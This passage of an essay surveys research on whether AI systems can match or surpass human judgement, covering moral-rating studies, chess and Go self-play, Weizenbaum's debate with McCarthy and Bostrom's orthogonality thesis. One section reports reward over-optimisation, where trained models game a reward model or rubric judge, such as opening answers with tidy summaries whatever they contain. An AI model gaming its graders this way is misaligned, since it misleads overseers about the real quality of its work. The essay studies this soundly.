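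Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages had 57 different values, partly because averaging hundreds of ratings produces many fractions that no single rater would give.

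In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words, or even one letter, in 30 of the scenarios behind the 2023 result so that the meaning changed. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models, including Centaur.

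| Act | People | GPT-4 (mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running on the course in a marathon to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

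On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's. On the altered ones, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.61 for Centaur and to 0.53 for the small version of GPT-4. People moved their ratings by an average of 2.2 points when the wording changed, Centaur by 1.25 and GPT-4 by 0.42. Centaur's extra training on human choices did not help, since plain Llama did about as well. The models had apparently linked certain phrases with certain ratings, much as Delphi had with "if it made everybody happy". All four are old by now, and a current system would probably not condemn a man for running a marathon, but the scores on the original scenarios did not reveal that these models would.

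Other researchers found that models react to changes that ought not to matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" could change models' answers to moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, they showed a stronger preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, than people did.

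In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias the human participants didn't share. Such a model might answer "no" both when a manager asks whether to report a colleague's fraud and when she asks whether to keep quiet about it. In the published version, Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the tuning that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases mainly to the tuning. If so, the companies introduced some of the difference between models and people after the models had learned from human writing. This is evidence against treating the biases as a limit on what can be learned from examples.

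### Approval and motives

Researchers have also asked people to compare moral advice from machines and humans. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. An earlier study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), compared GPT-4 with the same column and included a panel of experts as well as lay people and business students. The experts' choices split 61 to 49 in GPT-4's favour, which was not a significant difference.

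People can prefer advice without finding it right, and a polite, well-organised answer has an advantage whatever its content. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans rate moral evaluations without telling them which came from GPT-4 and which from people. The raters preferred GPT-4's. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, which is a low standard for comparison, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Appiah sets a much higher standard, but he writes his column for readers who enjoy an essay rather than for raters scoring its correctness.

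Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how people and five models rate the character and motives of a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the doctor in an earlier study, and Wu and Dreher put the same questions to the models. On a six-point scale, people in the smaller group rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher for reporting than for silence, and every model also rated it higher.

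The models differed from people in how they rated the doctor's motives. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no more motivated to help others than one who kept silent (a change of −0.01), but every model rated this motive higher for the whistleblower, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also thought the whistleblower was more hostile towards colleagues, while the models' ratings of hostility hardly changed. When people saw hostility, they thought less of the doctor's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. The models therefore reached roughly the same verdict as people while rating the doctor's motives more favourably. The ratings alone do not show that either people or models inferred a motive before judging the doctor's character.

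Even Wu and Dreher used models released in 2024 and 2025, so the newest ones may be closer to people. That is not guaranteed, because developers mostly try to make models more useful rather than more like the typical person. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared many models' choices about whom a driverless car should spare with people's choices. Most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were slightly further from human preferences than the best GPT-4 model.

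### Agreeing with the average person

Nearly all these studies compare a model with an average, and people disagree with the average too. The question is how well one person would have done in the model's place. Suppose each person's rating of an act is the group's average plus a personal deviation. If the averages for different acts have a standard deviation of *a*, and the personal deviations have a standard deviation of *b*, a typical person's ratings correlate with the averages at about

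a/√(a² + b²).

Schröder and colleagues published the averages and spreads, so we can estimate this. For the original scenarios, *a* is about 2.9 and *b* about 1.6, which gives 0.88. The models, at 0.97 or more, matched average opinion better than a typical person would. For the altered scenarios, people disagreed much more and the averages lay closer together, so *a* is about 1.3 and *b* about 2.3, which gives 0.49, slightly worse than Centaur's 0.61. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because it treats people who rate everything generously as if they disagreed about each act. The fall from 0.99 to 0.61 shows that the models predicted average opinion badly on the altered scenarios, but a person might have done no better from her own opinions.

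A high correlation with the average is therefore good evidence that a machine has learned what most people think, but not that it judges like any particular person, since very few people always hold the average opinion. A model that always gives the average opinion also hides disagreement, as Delphi's critics objected. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) collects mixed results on whether models can reproduce the spread of human answers. Some models can approximate it if researchers word the prompt carefully, but small changes in formatting can undo this.

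Copying experts doesn't avoid the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts on cases. It needed a definite answer to every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. A program could imitate one ethicist's judgement perfectly, and half her colleagues might still think it was wrong.

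### The same rating by a different route

Loru and colleagues looked more directly at how models reach judgements, using the reliability of news sites. Their preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), compared ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.1 with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that assess news sites by set criteria. It also examined which words the models associated with reliable and unreliable sites. The version published in PNAS later that year tested six models and added people without expertise. The models and the people followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking at a site's content and justifying a rating.

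The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but the models used different criteria from the people. Loru and colleagues suggested that the models rely on associations between words and reputations, whereas people consider context, and that the models can rate a source as reliable because its tone sounds reliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues generalised this contrast with their seven fault lines.

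The design has two limits. Sites' reputations are widely discussed online, so a model may just be repeating many of the verdicts from its training. And the criterion a model names may not be what produced its rating. The same applies to people, who can sincerely cite reasons that had no effect on their choices, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. So the study gives good evidence that models and people *describe* their judgements differently, but weaker evidence about how either of them judges.

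### Copying a fly

One way to get the same process is to copy the brain that carries it out. The best-documented attempt uses the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to simulate nearly the whole brain. Each simulated neuron builds up charge from the signals it receives, gradually loses it, and fires if the charge passes a threshold. The map specifies which neurons it then affects, and its predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits them.

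When Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to feed. The simulation also predicted which other neurons would set off this movement, and most of these predictions proved correct when the researchers activated those neurons in living flies with light. The model was built almost entirely from a wiring diagram and covers the first steps of feeding and of cleaning the antennae.

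The simulated neurons all follow the same simple equation, and they do not learn. The model also leaves out hormones and other slow chemical signals, so it has no hunger. A real fly responds to sugar much more readily when it has not eaten. If Dreyfus was right that an animal's needs determine what matters to it, the simulation leaves out what makes sugar matter to a fly.

A wiring diagram may not be enough to simulate even a very small brain. Biologists published the connections of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many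 as a fruit fly's. Attempts to copy the brain therefore provide no evidence yet for or against the sceptics' claims about human judgement.

### When the answers match

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even if a machine's verdicts matched a person's, the process that produced them would still matter. He imagined a machine whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might type in an hour. It would pass Turing's test by looking up its replies, and Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox. Most people agree with him about that machine, which is a good reason to think matching answers can't settle whether something thinks as people do.

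Nobody could build it, however, because with only 1,000 possible things to say at each of 20 turns, it would need to store 10^60 conversations, and the earth contains about 10^50 atoms. Any imitator that fits in a real computer has to work from regularities, and it may pick up different ones from those that people use, so its process can affect its performance. The models that learned to associate cutting off an elder's beard with wickedness gave the right answer in most cases, but the wrong one when the elder wanted a shave. An editor would have no practical reason to prefer one of two processes if they gave the same verdicts in every case that could come up, but she has only seen them agree in the cases somebody tested.

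The same is true of a new human referee, whose brain no editor inspects. But the editor has dealt with people all her life and knows roughly how they go wrong. They get tired, favour their friends and skip the appendix. She can't assume that a machine with an equally good record will fail in the same places, so she has to test it on papers that a person would have no trouble with.

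## Does learning from people limit machines to what people know?

An editor who accepts that a machine and a human referee make different mistakes may still doubt that the machine can exceed the knowledge of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. In this modern form of the dependence premise, sceptics argue that if a system gets its sense of what matters from people, it also gets their blind spots, and that these limit how well it can perform.

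People can teach a machine by supplying examples and by judging its results, and the sceptic has to argue separately about each. A chess teacher does the first when she shows a pupil her own games and the second when she marks his moves. The pupil could copy her openings and then learn from his wins and losses instead of her marks.

### Three advisers

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A machine that copied the majority's answer would therefore be right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the advisers it learned from.

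The gain depends on the advisers being independent. If all three took their answers from the same textbook, they would be right or wrong together, and the majority would be right only 70% of the time. If they used the textbook for half the questions and worked out the rest separately, the majority would be right 74.2% of the time. Adding more advisers doesn't solve this. If any two advisers' votes have a correlation of ρ, the total vote of N advisers is only as reliable as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred advisers are about as reliable as two independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this formula to groups of language models.

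Shared errors are common. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that large studies of professional forecasters suggest the average forecast is often only modestly better than that of a forecaster picked at random. Language models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so an editor who consults five models about a manuscript may get little more than one opinion.

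### Better than the players it copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for the majority effect in chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of human games. They did not show the models a board, give them the rules or reward them for winning. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

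The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. Training gives each move a probability, which is roughly the share of players who would make it. A model that picks moves at random with these probabilities will blunder about as often as people do. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of their set-up, such a model cannot beat the best player it learned from. But a program can favour the more likely moves by using a lower "temperature", τ, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With τ = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. When τ is close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

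Much of the benefit came from a few positions. A low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until she makes one serious blunder, and a vote removes it if other players blunder in different positions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this also explains why the 1500 model did not improve on its teachers. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes many random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a careless 2000, because most players at that level lack some knowledge of chess that a vote can't supply. Zhang and colleagues warned that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

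Several of the same researchers later described two more ways a model can outperform its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts about fictional people and places, so that the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They began with the majority effect. When each of 100 simulated experts had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about twenty experts agreed on each true answer while the other eighty gave many different false ones.

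People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so their errors may not cancel out. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, with lawyers, for instance, producing most of the text about law. It can also combine facts from different sources. If one person writes that a composer was born in a certain town, and another that the town is in Moravia, the model may be able to answer a question that neither of them could. Scientists have made discoveries in a similar way, by connecting results from separate fields. But the model can combine only what somebody has already recorded. If it learned from examples alone, it could draw on more knowledge than any one person has and still repeat a mistake that everybody makes.

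### Judging before the results are in

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, were more worried about people as judges. Sutton helped develop temporal-difference learning, and Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go. They objected to what they called human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without observing its consequences. If a machine proposes an experiment that the rater thinks is pointless, training will make the machine less likely to propose such experiments, even if this one would have worked. Silver and Sutton thought relying on prejudgement usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling", because the machine cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

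Adding more raters may make this worse. If each of three raters independently recognises a good but unfamiliar idea 30% of the time, the majority recognises it only 21.6% of the time. The calculation is the same as for the three advisers, but here each rater is usually wrong, so voting makes a wrong result more likely.

Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from consequences instead. A machine that designs materials could get its reward from their measured strength, and one that gives health advice from the user's sleep and resting heart rate. People can also report consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

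People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, so "impenetrable" is too strong a word for the limit. Many readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either, and a model trained on their ratings could become a better novelist than any of them. The limit comes where raters can no longer tell good work from better work. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this, concluding that performance depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, not on its overall accuracy. Raters who reliably reject bad manuscripts but can't tell a good one from an excellent one will probably produce a machine that writes good manuscripts rather than excellent ones.

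### Go without human games

AlphaGo had already shown that a program can surpass the human examples it learns from if people don't judge the results. It began by learning to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. During its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, commentators thought one of its moves was a mistake, but Go players now regard it as brilliant. If a human rater had been judging the program's moves, they might well have trained it not to play that one.

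Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human examples as well. Their program, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with the rules and random play. For each position, its neural network produced a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who would win. The program then explored 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network as a guide, and gave each move a new probability π according to how often the search had chosen it. These new probabilities usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's own. At the end of the game, the result z was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to lower this quantity:

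(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The squared part is large if the network misjudged who would win. The rest is the −log p penalty that developers use for language models, but here the network had to predict the moves its own search preferred, not those of a person. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's numbers small. A better network made the next search stronger, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from.

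After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught one but lost to it at Go. The self-taught program rediscovered several standard corner sequences and eventually chose some previously unknown variations over them. In Go, at least, a machine could outperform people without reproducing human thinking or even learning from human examples.

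Developers of language models now combine human examples with results that a program can check. AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, according to Silver and Sutton. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. The human proofs matter because training works by strengthening successful attempts, and a system that started with no knowledge might never succeed at a hard problem. Silver's new company is trying to do without human examples. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, but their announcement is not evidence that this will work.

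### What counts as winning?

Sceptics can answer that Go and formal proofs are unusually easy cases, because their rules define success. No rule settles whether a prison sentence is just, a poem is good or a tax is fair. In ethics, taste and policy, the standard is human evaluation, so we can't replace the raters with a more objective measurement. Developers face this problem too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on checkable answers works well where there is a known correct answer, but many of the tasks people most want models to do, such as giving medical advice, have no such answer.

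Measuring consequences does not remove the need to evaluate them. Carbon dioxide levels can show whether a climate policy worked, but not whether it was worth the jobs lost. Even calling a cake tasty after eating it is a value judgement, although a better informed one than an opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton seem to accept this. They suggested that a network could choose which measurements to reward according to the user's goal, and that feedback on the user's satisfaction could be used to correct the network. The machine's aims would then still depend on human evaluation.

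But people can set a standard without limiting how well a machine meets it. Suppose developers trained a machine referee on whether other laboratories later reproduced each paper's results. It might become much better than human referees at spotting unreliable work. To teach it which questions are worth asking, the developers would have to rely on what scientists later found valuable, which is also human evaluation. But those scientists would know more than the original referees did, so the machine could still learn to beat the referees. The sceptics are right that we cannot train a machine to judge importance without human evaluation somewhere, but they still have to explain why the machine could do no better than the particular people who rated its work.

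### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising too far for a reward model's predictions. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to predict which answers it would score higher. They then selected answers that scored well with a small model, or trained a language model to produce them. As they optimised further, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

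One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. Gao and colleagues let d measure how far this selection moved the answers from the model's original behaviour. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The true score, meaning the large model's, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

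where α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R is 0.75 when d is 1, reaches its peak of 1 when d is 2, and is back to 0 when d is 4. By then the chosen answers are no better than the model's ordinary ones, though their predicted ratings are higher than ever. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

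This happens because a search for the highest predicted rating also finds answers that the reward model overrates. The problem resembles that of the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. A reward model's ratings may match people's on ordinary answers but not on strange ones, and strong optimisation tends to produce strange answers.

Newer training methods have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues trained a model to give medical answers that met written lists of criteria, with a second language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. A model can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the summary contains. In *MetaRubric*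 (2026), judges gave credit for required information that was missing from the answer. Leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each step reduced the decline in Yang and colleagues' study but did not eliminate it. Both judges in that study were models, so it does not show directly what doctors would have thought of the answers.

Collecting more ratings helps, but perhaps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimated that the greatest improvement a reward model can support grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons it learned from. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would make the improvement only about 41% larger. Their proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, and their experiments again used a large model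 in place of human raters. The rate may therefore be different for human ratings.

Over-optimisation gives sceptics good evidence that current reward models are not a full substitute for human judgement. The specification premise is true if it is about these models. But over-optimisation does not show that a machine can't exceed its raters, because developers can stop training before the peak, or ask people to rate the strange new answers and update the reward model. People also over-optimise. A researcher whose promotion depends on how many papers she publishes may split one good paper into four, which raises her publication count but makes her work worse.

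### Predicting what people would decide

Even if human evaluation is the standard, a machine might predict it better than any one person does. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested this with 555 combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviours were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each combination. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's ratings were. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

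The models still made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated that people would rate reading in church at 2.73, but their average rating was 6.43. It estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but the average was 7.72. The models' errors were also correlated, so averaging their estimates would not remove all of them.

The comparison also somewhat favoured the models, because Strimling and colleagues asked them to predict the average rating but asked people for their own opinions. They argued that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is are also estimating what their society accepts. That is plausible for belching in a lift, but less so for a moral question on which someone knows she is in the minority. A fairer test would ask both people and models to predict the average rating.

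An average of quick ratings doesn't measure people's considered judgement, in the sense of what they would think after learning the facts, hearing objections and reflecting. To test whether a machine can predict considered judgement, researchers could ask models and other people to predict what a group will conclude about a difficult case, such as how long a prison may keep someone in isolation, and then give the group evidence and several days to discuss it. The researchers would have to decide whom to include in the group. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that models can inherit culturally skewed norms, so the models in this test may also favour some groups' views.

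Whether a machine that repeatedly won this contest would have outperformed people depends on what makes a moral answer right. If the right answer is whatever people would conclude on reflection, the machine would be right more often than any single judge or ethicist. It could not outperform the whole group, whose conclusion defines the right answer, but neither could any human being. If moral questions have answers that everybody might get wrong, accurate prediction is not enough. In a society where nearly everyone would defend slavery even after reflection, the machine that best predicted their verdict would classify slavery as acceptable. A lone abolitionist who assumed her neighbours shared her view would predict their verdict badly but be right about slavery.

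### Teachers who had teachers

Like everyone else, the abolitionist learned most of what she knew from other people, and her teachers' mistakes limited her too. Silver and Sutton imagined training a machine on human thought from 5,000 years ago, and suggested that it might have explained physical events by spirits. A child who grew up then would have done the same. People got beyond such explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds when the results disagreed. The dependence premise alone therefore doesn't give people an advantage over machines. Sceptics need to add that people can correct what they have been taught and that machines can't.

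For factual questions, it is already hard to maintain that learning from people limits machines to what people know. AlphaGo Zero corrected itself by playing, and a program that writes code can run it and check whether it works. A language model that answers only from what it learned in training can't test its answers as a scientist with a laboratory can, but developers can give it tools for doing so.

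In ethics, correction often begins with people who object to how others treat them. Prisoners described what months alone in a cell had done to them, and some readers who had thought solitary confinement acceptable changed their minds. Most of these readers had never experienced it themselves. A machine can learn from the same testimony, though it may have no experience of its own to add.

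## Must a machine share human values to outperform people?

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep certain decisions away from computers, however intelligent the computers became. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had written the conversation program ELIZA. As Berry (2024) recounts in *Judging Computation*, he was greatly worried that users believed the program was intelligent.

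Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw deciding as a computation that people can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, a hospital's computer decides who gets a kidney by adding up points for tissue match, age and time on the waiting list, but the committee that set the points chose what should count.

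Weizenbaum wrote, in a passage that Berry (2023) quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". They might even reach correct decisions in some cases, though always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought the limits on using computers were ultimately ethical. Since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, he argued, people should not give them work that demanded wisdom.

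### McCarthy's five points

John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in March 1976. McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's position was hard to determine because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy attributed five main points to the book. Weizenbaum (1976) answered them in turn in *A Response to John McCarthy*, and McCarthy replied within days.

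McCarthy took Weizenbaum's book to claim that computers can never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied saying this and quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He had also warned against calling something impossible for computers just because nobody knows how to do it yet. He did claim that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through experiences unlike a human being's.

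McCarthy (1976) countered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world "surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, wrote books that sighted readers follow easily. So a mind can do without much ordinary experience. But Keller got hungry, had friends and grew old, and a computer does none of these things. Weizenbaum could therefore have accepted the example without giving up his claim.

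Ten years later, McCarthy (1986) made a better argument in *Reply to Weizenbaum*. He set no limit on what a program might learn about people by scientific experiment, and he pointed out that humans know more about viruses, dogs and apes than these know about themselves. A vet can tell that a dog's kidneys are failing although she has never been a dog. She may still not understand why certain things interest the dog, which is closer to the kind of knowledge Weizenbaum had in mind. McCarthy called his expectation "just an opinion" and thought it was too early to tackle the problem. He compared the dispute to an argument about whether people will ever travel to other galaxies.

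Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed that one of the book's main points was the moral claim that there are tasks computers should not do. Weizenbaum's chief example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the frontal lobes also "cures" certain mental disorders, but does terrible harm. A surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while operating, but nobody should lead the patient to see himself that way, and Weizenbaum feared that computer therapy would.

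McCarthy preferred to say that such surgery doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. The meaning of "cure" matters here. If it covers everything that is good for a patient, a harmful computer therapist has failed at its job, and better engineering might fix it. Weizenbaum believed that part of the good lay in having another person as the therapist, which no engineering can supply. That may be a reason to keep machines out of the job, but it doesn't show a limit on their abilities.

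The other three points have little to do with how well machines perform. McCarthy thought that Weizenbaum blamed science for a wrong view of life, and Weizenbaum replied that any system of thought impoverishes people's view of the world if they accept no other. When McCarthy objected to the claim that science is not the main source of knowledge, Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy had learned from science that his children were his own. McCarthy admitted that he had misstated the point and instead called science the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, though he said this wording did not satisfy him either. They also quarrelled about whether the book treated certain people and institutions as bad, above all the Department of Defense. McCarthy offered to leave that dispute out of a public debate at MIT and to discuss, among other questions, whether it is impossible for a computer to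 understand humans. In September Weizenbaum (1976) still remarked that McCarthy seemed disinclined to "correct" his review.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to find the argument under the polemics. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
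2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be put into any language.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Only the second step is about what computers can do, and even that step is not a claim about performance. A doctor who has never been depressed may not fully understand depression, yet she can be better at treating it than most people who have had it. Buchanan also found the first step hard to apply, because it is sometimes good to treat people as anonymous, as in a secret ballot. He thought that Weizenbaum's outlook, taken to extremes, would rank the worst human decision-makers above the best possible program.

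Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He argued that social scientists can say how much culture a judge or psychiatrist must share with the people they deal with, and that a computer would not share enough. Kuipers called this a technical judgement, not a moral one, which makes it easier to test and overturn than Weizenbaum's objection. Current language models have been trained on far more of any country's newspapers, novels and court reports than a judge has read, so they share at least the part of a culture that people write down.

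Weizenbaum's own objection applies even if the computer performs well. He wrote in 1972 that when a machine gives the verdict, no human is responsible for it any longer, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. Elections show how strong this kind of objection can be. Even if a program could correctly predict every vote in the country, we would still hold the election, because people are entitled to decide who governs them, and they haven't done so when a program has only predicted their votes.

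The claim that computers should not judge court cases is separate from the claim that they cannot judge them well, and only the second bears on whether a machine must share human values to outperform people. If a machine judge got most cases wrong, that would be reason enough to keep it out of court, even without Weizenbaum's ethical argument. His argument matters most if the machine does well, so showing that a program sentences more consistently than judges do would not answer him.

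### Any goal with any intelligence

Weizenbaum had said that a machine could be extremely intelligent and remain alien to us. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar idea its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, in his paper "The Superintelligent Will": "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom explained that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He imagined a machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal was to make as many paperclips as possible.

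The usual model of rational choice makes the idea clearer. An agent picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

Σ P(o | a) U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o that might follow. P(o | a) is how probable the action makes that outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent wants it. Suppose a program estimates that a journal's referees would catch a false claim in a paper's abstract with probability 0.9, and one in its appendix with probability 0.1. An editor who wants to catch errors would use these estimates to send an extra referee to the appendix, while a fraud would use them to hide a false claim there. The two have opposite U's but the same P, and a more accurate P would help either of them.

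Bostrom noted that the thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not give anyone a desire, but he did not want it to depend on that view. Even if there are moral facts, and anybody who fully grasped them would want to act on them, a machine might still be superb at planning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

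If Bostrom's thesis is true, a machine could lack every human value and still predict and plan better than any person, so a machine's lack of human values does not show that it can't outperform people. The thesis doesn't establish that anyone can build such a machine, because Bostrom made a claim about which minds are possible and gave no method for making one.

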